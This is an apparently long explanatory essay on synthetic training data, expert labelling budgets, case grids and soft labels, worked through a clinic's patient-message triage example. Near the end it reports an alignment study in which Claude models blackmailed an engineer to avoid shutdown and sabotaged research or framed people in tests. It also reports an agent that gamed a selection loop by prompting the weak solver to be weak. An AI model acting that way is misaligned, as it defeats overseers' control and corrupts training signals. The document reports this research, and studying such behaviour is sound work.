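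The clinic could use the leaflet for the dizzy man's new tablets in the same way. If it lists dizziness as a common early effect and warns against stopping suddenly, a model can write an accurate reply and a second model can verify it. But the clinic can't tell from the leaflet whether a nurse should ring him today. Grounding protects mainly against errors of fact. Bashir and colleagues even told the generating model to ignore case law and commentary, where lawyers find much of their guidance on applying a statute when its wording doesn't decide the case. A mistake in the source will also appear in every example that depends on it.

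### Where an hour of expert time goes furthest

An expert could spend the same hour writing cases, deciding them, correcting a model's drafts, writing a rubric or building the test set.

Writing cases is usually a poor use of a nurse's time, because the clinic already has 20,000 real messages and models are good at generating more. The exception is a case that neither source would supply, such as a dangerous message that a nurse remembers from another job.

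Deciding cases is harder to hand over to a model. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (2025) compared leading models with human experts on five datasets from three specialised fields. Reasoning models did only slightly better than ordinary ones, usually not by a statistically significant margin, and still did worse than the experts. Letting several models discuss an item improved the results. Models have improved since August 2025, so the clinic should run its own comparison before relying on these findings.

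An hour spent on a rubric or a labelling guideline can affect thousands of examples. A model can do some of that work too. *Thomson* (2026), a report on training models for specialised fields, describes a process in which a model drafts the guideline, people revise it against a list of eight common weaknesses, and a second model pass looks for any that remain. People have to look for unconscious bias and ethical oversights themselves, because the report doesn't trust a model to catch them. (Whether experts write better scoring rubrics than models do is a separate matter.)

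The test set is the last thing the clinic should delegate to a model. If a model writes the training data and decides the test cases, a mistake it makes in both will look like a correct answer. Imamovic and colleagues likewise recommend checking a model's labels against a high-quality human benchmark for every new task.

### What happens when people correct a model's answers

One possible compromise is to have a model do most of the work and experts correct its drafts. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this with 410 crowd workers, who labelled excerpts from community conversations. In the main experiment, the conversations were about Covid and vaccination in New York. Some workers saw only the excerpt, while others also saw GPT-4's suggested labels, either as text or already highlighted on the screen.

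The suggestions didn't save time. Workers without them spent 54 seconds per excerpt on average, and workers with them spent between 66 and 79 seconds. Some of the extra time may have been spent answering a question about whether the suggestions were helpful, which only the workers with suggestions were asked. Those workers did feel more confident.

The workers also followed the suggestions. Their majority labels overlapped with GPT-4's by 40% without help and by 81% to 87% with it. Telling workers that the suggestions came from AI didn't prevent this. Unaided workers applied the theme "basing decisions on data" to 4 of the 200 excerpts, while workers who had seen suggestions applied it to 19. Someone reading the second set of labels would get quite a different idea of why New Yorkers got vaccinated.

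This would be especially damaging in a test set. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its answers, although it was no better at the task in the second comparison. Agreement between people also becomes misleading, because nurses who all defer to the same suggestion will agree with each other, which raises alpha.

These were crowd workers doing a deliberately ambiguous task, and Schroeder and colleagues say experts might resist more. An experienced nurse would surely overrule a model that ignored chest pain. She might be less sure about the dizzy man, and the clinic most needs her own opinion in cases like his.

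A simple precaution is to show the model's answer only after the person has decided. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) did this in a project that inferred facts about speakers from what they said, and the model caught things that people had missed. When annotators reviewed the items on which they and the model disagreed, their original labels were nearly always right but often incomplete. For most labels, they had found only about half the examples. Because the review covered only disagreements, it exaggerates how much people miss overall.

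The clinic can do the same and store both of the nurse's answers. If she changes her mind because she had overlooked a line about breathlessness, the second answer is better. If she changes it only because the model disagreed, the clinic should keep the first.

### What laboratories still pay experts for

AI companies still buy a lot of expert work, much of it for cases, corrections and rubrics. *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, a CNN report (Gold, 2026), describes an emergency physician who asks a model questions based on her own patients and rewrites answers that are misleading, alarmist or unsafe. She works through Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI laboratories. Its experts also write rubrics with colleagues in their field and use them to grade answers. A PitchBook analyst put the market for such services at $17 billion or more.

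凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on a Chinese news site, follows a writer on another Mercor project. Several hundred people wrote questions that users might ask, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. Each task took hours. The client cancelled the project within days of the writer joining.

Advertised pay varies widely. *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, from the Swedish business site Dagens PS, reports Mercor rates of $110 to $250 an hour for doctors and $60 to $150 for lawyers. In October, PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reported that recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour. Mercor's total payments seem to have grown quickly, from over $1 million a day in Gold's February report to over $4 million a day in The Star's August article, *The work of helping AI destroy work*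 (2026).

Most of these figures come from Mercor, which sells expert labour. Its chief executive, Brendan Foody, told reporters that demand was three to four times what the company could supply, but he has an interest in customers and investors believing that. He told CNN that subjective tasks are harder to teach, giving the example of comedians from the *Harvard Lampoon* whom Mercor hired to write jokes and rubrics. People disagreed about what was funny, so he concluded that the project needed experts on humour from different places. That is plausible, but it would also bring Mercor more business. Palazzolo notes in *The Data Labeling Company Serving Chinese Model Builders* that customers of data-labelling companies have cut their spending at times.

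Laboratories with excellent models of their own still think expert work is worth buying, but their spending doesn't show how much of it a clinic needs.

### A budget for the clinic

Suppose the clinic has $6,000 and a nurse's time costs $60 an hour. If a nurse takes three minutes to make a decision and give a reason, each decision costs $3. Suppose also that a synthetic example costs five cents, including an automatic review by a second model.

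The clinic first needs a test set. This is an expert reference set of real cases that several experts decide independently and that stay out of training. The clinic picks 300 messages from the file, chosen so that about 100 are urgent, and all three nurses decide each one. This takes 45 hours and costs $2,700, nearly half the budget. The 100 messages from the agreement test can count towards the 300.

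A smaller test set would cost less but would measure the miss rate much less precisely. If a model misses 10% of urgent messages, a test with 100 of them would typically give a miss rate between 4% and 16%. With only 30, the result could be anything from almost zero to about 20%, so the clinic couldn't tell a safe model from a dangerous one.

| Item | Nurse hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Expert reference set: 300 messages, three nurses each | 45 | $2,700 |
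| Guideline for labelling and generation | 5 | $300 |
| Check of 300 synthetic examples, one nurse each | 15 | $900 |
| 500 expert training examples | 25 | $1,500 |
| 12,000 synthetic training examples | 0 | $600 |
| Total | 90 | $6,000 |

At ten hours a week, this takes the nurses nine weeks. When they check the synthetic examples, they should decide each case before seeing the model's decision. However many synthetic examples there are, checking 300 is enough to show whether the model's decisions differ from the nurses' in 5% of cases or 25%.

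The clinic's real choice is how to split its money between the last two training items. It could give up 200 expert examples and spend the $600 saved on another 12,000 synthetic ones. By Ashok and May's median estimates, that would be a bad trade on WANLI, where 200 human examples were worth about 17,000 synthetic ones, and a worse one on FairyTaleQA. It would be a good trade on ROPES and FEVER. If the clinic had to hire doctors at $180 an hour instead, 200 examples would cost as much as 36,000 synthetic ones. Buying synthetic data would then look better on every dataset except FairyTaleQA, where the two options would be about even.

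The clinic's task is more subjective than any of these, so I expect expert examples to be worth more there than the estimates suggest.

The clinic can test this cheaply. It sets aside 100 of the 500 expert examples and trains three models, one on the synthetic examples alone, one with 125 expert examples added, and one with all 400 that remain. If the third model does clearly better than the second on the 100 examples, more nurse time is probably worth buying. If they score about the same, the rest of the money can go on synthetic data. A hundred examples will reveal only large differences, but the clinic still shouldn't compare the models on its 300-message reference set. If it uses that set to pick the best model, the winner's score will be partly luck, as with the best of Borchers and colleagues' 40 measurements.

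## Choosing the cases the model will learn from

The clinic can pay for 12,000 synthetic messages and has to decide what they will be about. A model can learn a distinction only if its training cases contain it. Suppose the dizzy patients in the old file who got a call were all over 70 and on a new medicine, and those who didn't were all younger and on nothing new. A model trained on this file could learn that dizzy patients need a call if they are over 70, if they are on a new medicine, or only if both are true. All three rules fit the file, but they give different answers for the dizzy man, who is 58 and started his tablets on Monday. Another thousand messages with the same pattern wouldn't help. The clinic needs messages from some dizzy patients who are over 70 and on nothing new, and from some who are younger and on a new medicine.

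Real files contain many such coincidences because older people do start more medicines. The clinic can't change its mix of patients, but it can request synthetic messages without this pattern.

### A grid for the clinic

The designer first lists the facts that should move the decision. The nurses should help, because a fact that nobody lists will vary only by accident. Next comes a list of features that should make no difference but could mislead the model. A small version for the clinic might look like this:

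| Factor | Values | Should it move the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Main complaint | dizziness, chest pain, rash, back pain, fever | yes |
| Course | improving, steady, worsening | yes |
| Medicine | no change, new this week | yes |
| Other risk | none, one (such as pregnancy or a blood thinner) | yes |
| Tone | understated, plain, alarmed | no |
| Writing | short with typing errors, long and tidy | no |

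Crossing the first four factors gives 5 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 60 clinical situations. A model can write up each one in six styles, which makes 360 combinations of situation and style, with about 33 messages each. If each of the three nurses spends three minutes deciding each situation, they need nine hours in total.

If the nurses work from a bare list of facts, each decision applies to all six styles, so the understated version gets the same answer as the alarmed one. That should help correct a model's habit of reading polite messages as less urgent. But whether tone is irrelevant is a clinical question. A nurse may think that patients who sound frightened have often noticed something they can't put into words. In that case tone belongs in the list of facts, and the nurses have 180 situations to decide instead of 60.

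Many of the cells are easy. Worsening chest pain needs a call whatever the other factors are, so a model can get it right with a crude rule. To show the model when a call becomes necessary, the designer can take an easy case and change one fact in small steps: the patient felt dizzy once on standing up, has felt dizzy every time for three days, has fallen. At some step the nurses will probably start to disagree about whether to call, and the clinic should write more messages around that point.

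A grid also distorts how often each kind of case occurs. Only one in ten real messages needs a call, compared with perhaps half of those in the grid, and a model that learns the higher rate may recommend too many calls. If it wrongly flags one in ten of the 270 routine messages that arrive each day, it adds 27 unnecessary calls to the 30 that patients need. Adding routine messages in realistic numbers would reduce the problem, as would using real messages to adjust the model's threshold after training.

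A grid also misses cases its designer didn't think of. A patient who asks for a repeat prescription and mentions in the last line that she has stopped eating doesn't fit any of the 360 cells. This is a good reason to draw some training cases directly from the file.

### Fisher-R1

In *Fisher-R1*, Miao, Mu and colleagues (2026) built a much larger grid for statistical testing. Their model receives a scientific question and a dataset, chooses a statistical test, runs it, and decides whether the data show an effect. The task is more clearly defined than the clinical one because a reference analysis supplies the answer, but choosing the right test takes trained judgment.

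The grid crosses 27 statistical methods with five to seven study scenarios per method, four sample sizes, three effect sizes, two ways of asking the question and three random seeds. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, drafted one simulation script per method, and the researchers corrected the drafts. For each cell, the script generates a dataset, runs the appropriate test on it and stores the result as the answer. The same code produces the case and its answer, so no model has to guess the decision. The scenarios have the same role as tone in the clinic's grid, because they put the same statistical structure into studies of different subjects.

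The effect sizes are none, medium and borderline. Miao and colleagues set the borderline size by simulation, adjusting it until significance was in doubt. Borderline cases matter because the choice of test can reverse the conclusion. In one of their example tasks, a company compares the response times of two groups of servers, and a few requests take very long. The difference is significant at the usual cutoff of 0.05 under a test that compares ranks (p = 0.018), but not under one that compares averages (p = 0.071). If the difference were much bigger, both tests would agree, and a model that always compared averages would never lose points for it.

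The researchers trained small models on these tasks and tested them on 425 tasks from published economics and biology papers and from biostatistics teaching material. On the harder half, training raised the share of correct conclusions from 37.5% to 63.4% for a model with 7 billion parameters, compared with 58.3% for OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4. When the p-value also had to be close to the reference, the small model improved from 13.2% to 30.6%, about the same as GPT-5.4's 30.5%. So the gains from training on purely simulated cases carried over to real research data.

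Much of the improvement came from fewer operational failures, however. In a check of one attempt at each task, the original model failed for operational reasons on 43.5% of tasks, and the trained model on 8.5%. Errors in choosing the method fell only from 11.8% to 6.8%. The researchers also fine-tuned the original model on StatQA, an existing set of questions about choosing statistical methods, but only 47.1% of that version's conclusions on the harder half were correct. It had no reinforcement learning, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from the grid.

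Miao and colleagues covered one part of the grid sparsely, adding only 60 tasks with missing or absurd values to a corpus of 8,642. On test tasks with deliberately flawed data, the trained model was right 23.1% of the time under the stricter standard, compared with 57.2% on clean tasks. The untrained model showed a similar gap, so tasks with flawed data are probably just harder. But 60 examples is not many for a skill that statisticians need all the time.

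### Learning when a question has no answer

A study of questions that nobody can answer gives a stronger sign that thin coverage matters. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, 2026) asked 12 leading models whether a share price would be higher in ten trading days, which is close to a coin toss. The models could make a prediction, search the web or decline. They made a prediction 6.5% of the time when given only the question, and 54.0% of the time when also given a professional-looking panel of market indicators. In a second experiment, panels of invented numbers had almost the same effect as real ones.

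Aggarwal then trained a small model to decline such questions, using 540 synthetic cases about things like dice, coins, jars and timers. Half of the unanswerable cases included an impressive but useless panel. He matched these cases with others in which the panel did settle the question, so that the model wouldn't learn to decline whenever it saw a panel.

He also presented each case in several framings, some of which offered a web search, although no search can reveal a future coin toss. In an early version he picked the framings at random. The resulting model declined reliably when prompts used ordinary wording but failed when a prompt offered a search. Only 9.0% of the training examples combined a search offer with a tempting panel. Aggarwal raised that share to 25.5% and made the panels look more like real dashboards, and the next model did far better. Since he changed both at once, the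 result doesn't show which change mattered more. A designer should still count the examples in every important combination, because random sampling can easily produce too few of one.

The trained model made no predictions on the original share-price questions, with or without a panel. There were only 40 questions at each level of evidence, so its true rate of making predictions could still be as high as about 9%.

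Aggarwal also tested the model on cryptocurrency prices, sports results and the weather. The score is the percentage of unanswerable questions that the model declined minus the percentage of answerable ones that it declined. A perfect model scores 100, and a model that declines everything scores 0. The training set contained no cryptocurrency or weather questions, but it did contain 24 about sports, so he deleted those and trained again. He repeated both versions with different random seeds:

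| Training set | Runs | Cryptocurrency | Sports | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 540 cases | 6 | 62 to 100 | 83 to 100 | 75 to 100 |
| Without the 24 sports cases | 4 | 46 to 100 | 83 to 100 | 54 to 100 |

Deleting the sports cases made no clear difference to sports, so the model hadn't just memorised that kind of question. Results on the other two subjects became less stable, which suggests that 540 cases were barely enough. The spread between runs matters as much as the averages, because a model trained once on all 540 cases might have scored 100 or 62 on cryptocurrency, depending only on the random seed. The clinic should train its model several times before it attributes any change in scores to the cases.

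The test questions also had a flaw that a better grid would have avoided. Every unanswerable question contained the word "will" and none of the answerable ones did, so a model could have scored 100 by declining every question with that word. Aggarwal tested for this shortcut with 240 new questions. Some were about the future but easy to work out, such as whether an alarm set for 25 minutes from now will ring before the hour. Others were about the present but impossible to know, such as what a covered die shows. The trained model declined all the questions about the present and none of those about the future, so it hadn't learned the shortcut.

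The trained behavior did depend on having room to reason before answering, which the training cases had all provided. Varying the wording had not prepared the model for a rigid format that asked only for a decision and a probability. Under that format, one of the six runs scored 0 on all three subjects. One of the runs without sports cases gave a definite probability for all 48 of the unanswerable cryptocurrency and weather questions that came with full panels.

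This is one researcher's work on a very small model. Aggarwal knew which questions were unanswerable because he had built them that way, but the clinic has to ask a nurse whether a message contains enough facts to decide.

### Cases in pairs

The matched panels are an example of a more general method. *Bongard* (Ding, Jin and Ji, 2026) describes an open model from the company AgentBull that assigns probabilities to a fixed set of answers. Part of its training data comes from programs that generate small worlds with known rules and then make pairs of cases. Some pairs differ in one relevant fact and have different answers, while others differ in an irrelevant detail and have the same answer.

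Pairs of nearly identical messages are an efficient way to separate the effect of age from the effect of medicine. If two messages differ only in that one patient started new tablets this week, and the nurses would call only that patient, age can't explain the difference. For the dizzy man, the clinic could add a sentence saying he fell this morning, which should be enough to decide on a call. It could also add a sentence about his holiday, which should change nothing. If the clinic used only pairs in which the edit changes the decision, the model might learn to react to any small edit.

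Both members of a pair must go into the same set, training or test, because otherwise the model sees a near copy of a test case during training. Ding and colleagues assign related records to a set before they rewrite or pair them.

After its first stage of training, Bongard got both members of a pair right 97.7% of the time in rule worlds it had not seen before. It was much less reliable when the question changed and the facts didn't. On reworded and rearranged versions of questions, its accuracy was 75.7%, and on versions that reversed the question's logic it was only 44.8%. A second stage, which trained directly on different expressions of the same question, raised these to 85.9% and 71.1%. The first stage mixed the pairs with several other kinds of data, so these figures don't show how much the pairs helped. They do suggest that a model can follow changes in the facts and still stumble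 over wording. (Paired cases are also useful as a test of a finished model.)

### Autodata: searching for cases that teach

A grid depends on somebody knowing which factors matter. In *Autodata*, Kulikov and colleagues instead had an agent search for cases by trial and error. For questions about computer science papers, the procedure runs as follows:

1. A challenger model reads a paper and writes a question, some context, a reference answer and a rubric.
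2. A checking model rejects the question if the context gives away the answer or the rubric has gaps.
3. A weak solver answers three times, and a judge scores each answer against the rubric. The weak solver is Qwen3.5-4B, the model that will later learn from the data.
4. If the weak solver averages below 0.5, a strong solver about a hundred times larger also answers three times.
5. The system accepts the question if the strong solver averages at least 0.65 and beats the weak one by at least 0.20. Otherwise the agent tells the challenger what went wrong, and the challenger tries a new angle.

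With ordinary prompting, the weak solver averaged 0.677 and the strong one 0.696, a gap of 0.019. On the questions the loop accepted, the averages were 0.458 and 0.772, a gap of 0.314. The wider gap shows only that the search worked, since the rules rejected any question with a gap below 0.20. The loop averaged 6.6 rounds per accepted question, and 80% of the failures occurred because the question was too easy. The challenger usually started by asking for a general summary, then moved on to particular steps in a method or the reasons for a design.

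Whether the questions teach more is a separate matter. Kulikov and colleagues trained the weak solver on 1,300 questions of each kind and tested it on unused questions of both kinds:

| Training | Test on ordinary questions | Test on Autodata questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.630 | 0.366 |
| Ordinary questions | 0.727 | 0.500 |
| Autodata questions | 0.774 | 0.632 |

The Autodata questions worked better even on the ordinary test. But the same model, Kimi-K2.6, wrote the questions and rubrics, scored the answers during training and graded this test, so a student that had only learned what Kimi-K2.6 rewards would also have improved. Both versions of the student learned from Kimi-K2.6's scores, so using it as the grader probably exaggerates their gains over the untrained model more than it exaggerates the difference between them.

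#### When the cases are too hard

The legal experiment initially had the opposite problem, because ordinary prompting with court opinions and other public documents produced questions on which the weak solver averaged 0.159 and the strong one 0.717. Most of these questions would have met the computer science rules because the gap was so large. But when nearly all of a student's attempts score zero, GRPO provides almost no training signal.

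Kulikov and colleagues therefore replaced the fixed thresholds with a judge model that reviews the whole pattern of scores and suggests changes. If every attempt repeats the same boilerplate, the judge might suggest a question that requires the student to apply the ruling step by step. The weak solver's average rose to 0.283 while the strong solver's barely moved, so the gap narrowed from 0.558 to 0.415. The standard deviation of the student's scores on a given question rose from about 8 points to nearly 13. A case is useful for this kind of training if the student sometimes does well on it and sometimes badly, whatever the gap between the two solvers.

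The final test was PRBench-Legal, a set of 500 legal prompts with expert rubrics. With GPT-5 grading, the untrained student scored 0.280. Training on ordinary synthetic questions raised the score to 0.377, and training on Autodata questions to 0.441. The strong solver, which had no extra training, scored 0.404.

That is better evidence than the computer science test, because neither the prompts nor the rubrics came from the model that gave the rewards. Still, more than half of the gain came from ordinary synthetic questions made without the loop. Some of the rest may have come from the loop's questions resembling the test more closely. The loop shortened the questions from about 1,570 characters to 900, closer to the length of PRBench's prompts, and its judge had access to the solvers' PRBench scores. The two training sets also drew on different documents. The ordinary questions were a random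 sample, while the Autodata set contained only questions from documents on which the loop had succeeded.

In a third experiment, on mathematics and physics problems, Autodata questions again helped most on average, but the gain in score overstates how much the student's reasoning improved. In one analysis, 55% of the answers that went from wrong to right did so because the student had learned to be brief enough to finish before running out of space.

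### What a solver gap favours and discards

Choosing cases by the gap between two solvers favours anything that a larger model does better, which is sometimes judgment and sometimes recall of detail. Kulikov and colleagues found that some accepted questions depended on particular experimental figures in a paper. The agent also found that it could widen the gap by changing the weak solver's prompt to tell it to be weak, which makes the case worthless for training. The researchers added constraints to prevent this but say that they have only partly solved the problem.

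The questions the method discards could matter more for tasks that require expert judgment. In the computer science experiment, 13% of failed rounds failed because the strong solver couldn't answer reliably either. Some of those questions were presumably bad, but others may have been good questions that were too hard for both models, or questions on which reasonable answers can differ.

The case of the dizzy man could easily be rejected. Suppose the rubric rewards calling him today, and the strong solver recommends a call in one attempt and written advice in the other two. The solver's average score then falls below 0.65 and the system rejects the case, even though the nurses may be split in much the same way.

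Selection may work less well for understated messages. The strong solver might read a polite message about chest tightness as routine. If a careful nurse wrote the rubric, the solver fails and the case drops out. If a model that makes the same mistake wrote the rubric, the case can stay in the training data with the wrong answer. Either way, the student doesn't learn to recognise the danger.

A loop like this can discard enough cases that the rejects are worth checking. The computer science experiment started with more than 10,000 papers, accepted 2,800 questions and kept 1,300 after a final quality check. If the clinic uses such a loop, it should save the rejected messages and have a nurse read 50 of them, which takes two and a half hours. If she would want the model to learn from many of them, the acceptance rule is wrong.

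### Realism and variety

A well-planned set of cases can still be too clear-cut. In *Large Language Models Perform on Par with Experts Identifying Mental Health Factors*, Lorge, Joyce and Kormilitzin (2024) had psychiatrists label sentences from adolescents' Reddit posts, and from similar posts written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, for signs of trauma, symptoms, suicidal thoughts and so on. Agreement between psychiatrists, corrected for chance, was 0.60 on the real posts and 0.77 on the synthetic ones. GPT-4's agreement with the psychiatrists also rose, from 0.43 to 0.70. Since the psychiatrists found the synthetic posts easier too, GPT-4 can't have improved only because it was reading text like its own.

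The synthetic posts also had the wrong mixture of problems. Eating disorders were the second most common condition in them but only the eighth in the real posts, and self-harm was much rarer than it should have been. Lorge and colleagues suspect that the models relied on the examples in the prompt, which included eating disorders.

Both models are now obsolete, and the researchers ran them at the setting that gives the least varied output, so the size of the difference is only of historical interest. The underlying problem may well persist, because a model told to write about dizziness will tend to write a message that is plainly about dizziness, while a real patient might first spend four lines on a parking ticket.

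The clinic can check whether the synthetic messages are as hard to judge as real ones by having the nurses label 100 of each without knowing which are which. The two sets need a similar share of urgent messages, because alpha, the measure of agreement, depends on that share. If the nurses agree with each other much more often on the synthetic set, the synthetic messages are too easy. One remedy is to give the generator a real message and have it change only the facts that the grid requires, so that incidental details like the parking ticket remain.

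Another idea is to use several generators. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) started with about 15,000 questions and answers written by people. They replaced the answers with ones from either a Llama model or a mixture of four different models, then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on the result. The synthetic answers were about three times as long as the human ones but less varied in wording. Llama 3.1 predicted human-written text better after training on the mixture than after training on the Llama answers alone, and better than it had before any fine-tuning.

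The single source in this comparison was always a Llama model, and so was the student, so training on four generators may have helped because of the variety or because three of the four were not from the student's family. The questions also stayed the same throughout, so the experiment tested variety in answers and not in cases. Even the difference between human and synthetic answers was small when measured by meaning instead of wording. Four generators might easily give the clinic four styles of writing about the same dizzy patient. They are worth using for the variety in style, since adding them costs almost nothing, but the variety in clinical facts has to come from the grid and the file.

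### Repeated training on model output

The most serious worry about variety is "model collapse", a common name for the decline in a model's output after training on the output of earlier models. Schaffelder and Gatt note that researchers define the term in different and sometimes inconsistent ways, so they can disagree about whether the same results show collapse. Researchers agree more widely that such training can distort and narrow what a model produces. Schaffelder and Gatt cite a 2024 study by Shumailov and colleagues, which found that models fine-tuned repeatedly on their own output gradually lost the ability to model human text. Another study they cite found that vocabulary and sentence structure narrowed more than meaning did.

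Rare cases could vanish when models learn from data that earlier models wrote. Suppose one real message in 300 concerns a particular drug reaction, so a set of 12,000 that matched this rate would contain 40. If each model writes about the reaction half as often as it appears in the model's training data, the first synthetic set contains 20 such messages. The second set, written by a model trained on the first, contains 10, and the fifth contains one or two. Adding the same real messages to every set prevents this, because the count can't fall below the number of those messages that concern the reaction.

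How much developers should worry about collapse therefore depends on whether they train on generated data repeatedly and whether they add information from outside the model along the way. Most of the projects described above trained a model only once, on cases that drew on an outside source such as a simulator, a court opinion or a research paper. Schaffelder and Gatt also fine-tuned for only one round, so their results can't show that mixing generators would hold off collapse over many rounds.

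This danger is small for the clinic's first model but may grow by the third or fourth if each model writes the training messages for the next. The file may also change as more patients use chatbots to write to the clinic. The clinic should mark every synthetic message as synthetic and keep the 20,000 old messages, with their dates, for as long as the rules on patient records allow.

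## Producing the decisions and the reasons for them

Each of the clinic's 12,000 synthetic messages needs an answer for the model to learn from. The clinic must decide what an answer consists of and who supplies it. The four options are shown here for the dizzy man, whom two of the three nurses would call today.

| Form of the answer | Example | What it can teach | What the model still has to guess |
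|---|---|---|---|
| One decision | "Call today" | which answer goes with this message | which facts mattered |
| Distribution | call 67%, wait 33% | how far nurses split on it | why they split |
| Decision with reasons | "Call today: he could fall, and he may stop the tablets on his own" | which facts mattered here | how the reason carries over to other complaints |
| Document of principles | a page on why new medicines call for caution | the general rule and its purpose | how to apply it to a given message |

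### Single decisions and distributions

If the clinic trains on "call today", training pushes the model's probability of that answer towards 100%, although a third of the nurses disagree. With a distribution, the usual training loss is the cross-entropy, which for two possible answers is:

loss = −[p × log(q) + (1 − p) × log(1 − q)]

Here p is the share of nurses who would call and q is the probability the model gives to calling. For the dizzy man, p is 2/3. The loss is 0.84 when q is 0.9 and reaches its minimum, 0.64, when q is 2/3. With the single decision "call today", p is 1 and the loss keeps falling as q approaches 1.

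The clinic can get the same effect from the nurses' separately stored labels, without writing distributions. If the man's message appears in the training set three times, twice with "call" and once with "wait", the average loss is the same.

If a model learns the distribution of nurses' decisions, the clinic can choose its own threshold for calling a patient. A needless call wastes a few minutes and a missed one could end in a fall, so the clinic might decide to call every patient whom at least a quarter of nurses would call. The patient with the rash would then get a call, because one nurse in three wanted to call him. A model that had learned only majority decisions would leave him until the next day.

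Like a low agreement figure, though, a target of 67% doesn't show why the nurses split.

A model can also pick the right answer but fail to match the split between answers. *Verdict* (Chouhan and Perry, 2026) tests small models that choose between fixed options in questions about subjects such as invoices, customer service and security alerts. The benchmark's labels are probability distributions from a small teacher model. Jev, a commercial system, picked the labels' top answer 73% of the time, and its confidence in its top answer was on average within about three percentage points of its accuracy. But its full distributions were further from the labels than a uniform guess, with a KL divergence of 0.83 compared with 0.44. KL divergence is the amount by which the loss exceeds its lowest possible value. In the example above, it is 0.20 when q is 0.9. Jev had probably put almost no probability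 on answers to which the labels gave some weight. Chouhan and Perry's own model, which trained directly on the benchmark's distributions, scored 0.08.

### Averaging three teachers

Chouhan and Perry also wanted a general decision model that could answer unfamiliar kinds of questions without further training. They had Claude Sonnet 5 design 96 workflows in 24 fields such as insurance, logistics and law, each with six to nine underlying factors and five questions. For each case, they sampled values for the factors and had a model write up the situation. Three teacher models from different families (DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen) then each divided 100 points among the possible answers, and the average became the training target. This produced 9,277 decisions from 1,859 cases.

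The targets looked good because the teachers agreed on the top answer 79% to 83% of the time, and only 9% of the averaged distributions had nearly all their probability on one answer.

The models trained on them did very badly. On the benchmark, whose workflows they had never seen, they gave the top answer 25% to 34% of the time. Random guessing would have scored 31%, and a baseline that ignored the case and used only the frequency of each answer scored 47%. Training on the corpus and then on the benchmark's own cases brought no gain either.

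The labels don't seem to have been the problem, because a 32-billion-parameter model with the same labelling prompt matched the benchmark's top answer 70% of the time. Chouhan and Perry blame the cases, because they had sampled the factors uniformly. This made severe combinations far too common, and the students learned to predict high severity. The clinic's grid would distort frequencies in the same way. But the distortion can't be the whole explanation, since the students also scored only 42% to 53% on unused workflows from the same corpus, which had the same distortion. Chouhan and Perry conclude that a general model would need many more kinds of workflow. Their students were also tiny, with at most 395 million parameters, and a larger one might have learned more from the same data.

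Agreement between teacher models is weak evidence that a student model will learn anything from their labels. It may not even show that the teachers can do the task. When Chouhan and Perry had two strong models label real office emails, the two agreed 92.5% of the time on whether an email needed escalating. Corrected for chance, their agreement was only 0.16, because both had marked almost no emails as needing it.

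### Adding reasons to decisions

The best evidence on reasons comes from Anthropic, whose Claude models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training Claude Sonnet 4 not to do this. Before the extra training, the model made the misaligned choice an average of 22% of the time across three tests, which tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

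They first had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios much like the tests, in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. A model judge kept only the transcripts in which the assistant resisted. Training on about 10,000 of these (30 million tokens) lowered the rate only to 15%. Choosing transcripts by the score of Anthropic's preference model worked even worse, probably because that model was poor at recognising good behaviour in such scenarios.

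Next, the researchers added an instruction to Claude's prompt while it wrote the assistant's answers, then deleted the instruction before training. The most effective instruction they tried was to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to people. The judge again kept only transcripts with the right action. These answers discussed the ethics of the situation more often than the earlier ones, which had tended to pass over the temptation. Training on them cut the rate to about 3%.

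| Training data | Tokens | Misaligned choices |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | none | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, right action | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, right action, reasoning about values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, larger set | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The comparison between 15% and 3% is fairly well controlled because the assistant acted correctly in both sets, and the result was similar when the researchers cut each set to 8,000 transcripts. One pair of transcripts, in which the assistant refuses to cheat both times, shows the difference. In the first, it refuses after assessing its goals at length and mentioning integrity once. In the second, it lists its obligations and looks for a legitimate way to object.

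Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. That is plausible, but the extra instruction changed the reasons and also encouraged openness, caution and deference to people, and the student may have picked up those habits directly. A stricter test, which Kutasov and colleagues don't report, would keep the decisions and replace the reasons with equally long ones that don't support them.

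The experiment also had an advantage over the clinic in that a judge could reliably throw out the wrong decisions, because anyone can see whether an assistant blackmailed somebody. The result shows that reasons add a great deal to decisions already known to be right, but not that they help when the decision is in doubt, as it is for the dizzy man. A persuasive reason for a wrong decision may well do more harm than the wrong decision alone.

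### The "difficult advice" set

The last row of the table is the most surprising because the user, not the assistant, faces the temptation. In this set, a user asks for advice about a dilemma in which he could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around some form of oversight. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automatic defences should be allowed to affect more than 10% of the network without human approval. The assistant declines to name a threshold, suggests automating the easily reversible measures first, and asks what went wrong when an earlier automatic response cut off 47,000 customers.

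This set achieved the same result as 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the tests, with about one twenty-eighth of the text. The model also did better on a broader alignment assessment, one of several checks on whether it had learned more than the test. Claude made the data in six steps:

1. Divide Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave, into sections.
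2. For each section, invent scenarios in which a user needs help with a difficult problem of moderately high stakes.
3. Draft the user's message.
4. Review the message and improve it, for instance by removing background that no real user would give.
5. Write a first answer, under an instruction to follow the constitution.
6. Review the whole conversation next to the relevant section of the constitution, and rewrite the answer to match it as closely as possible.

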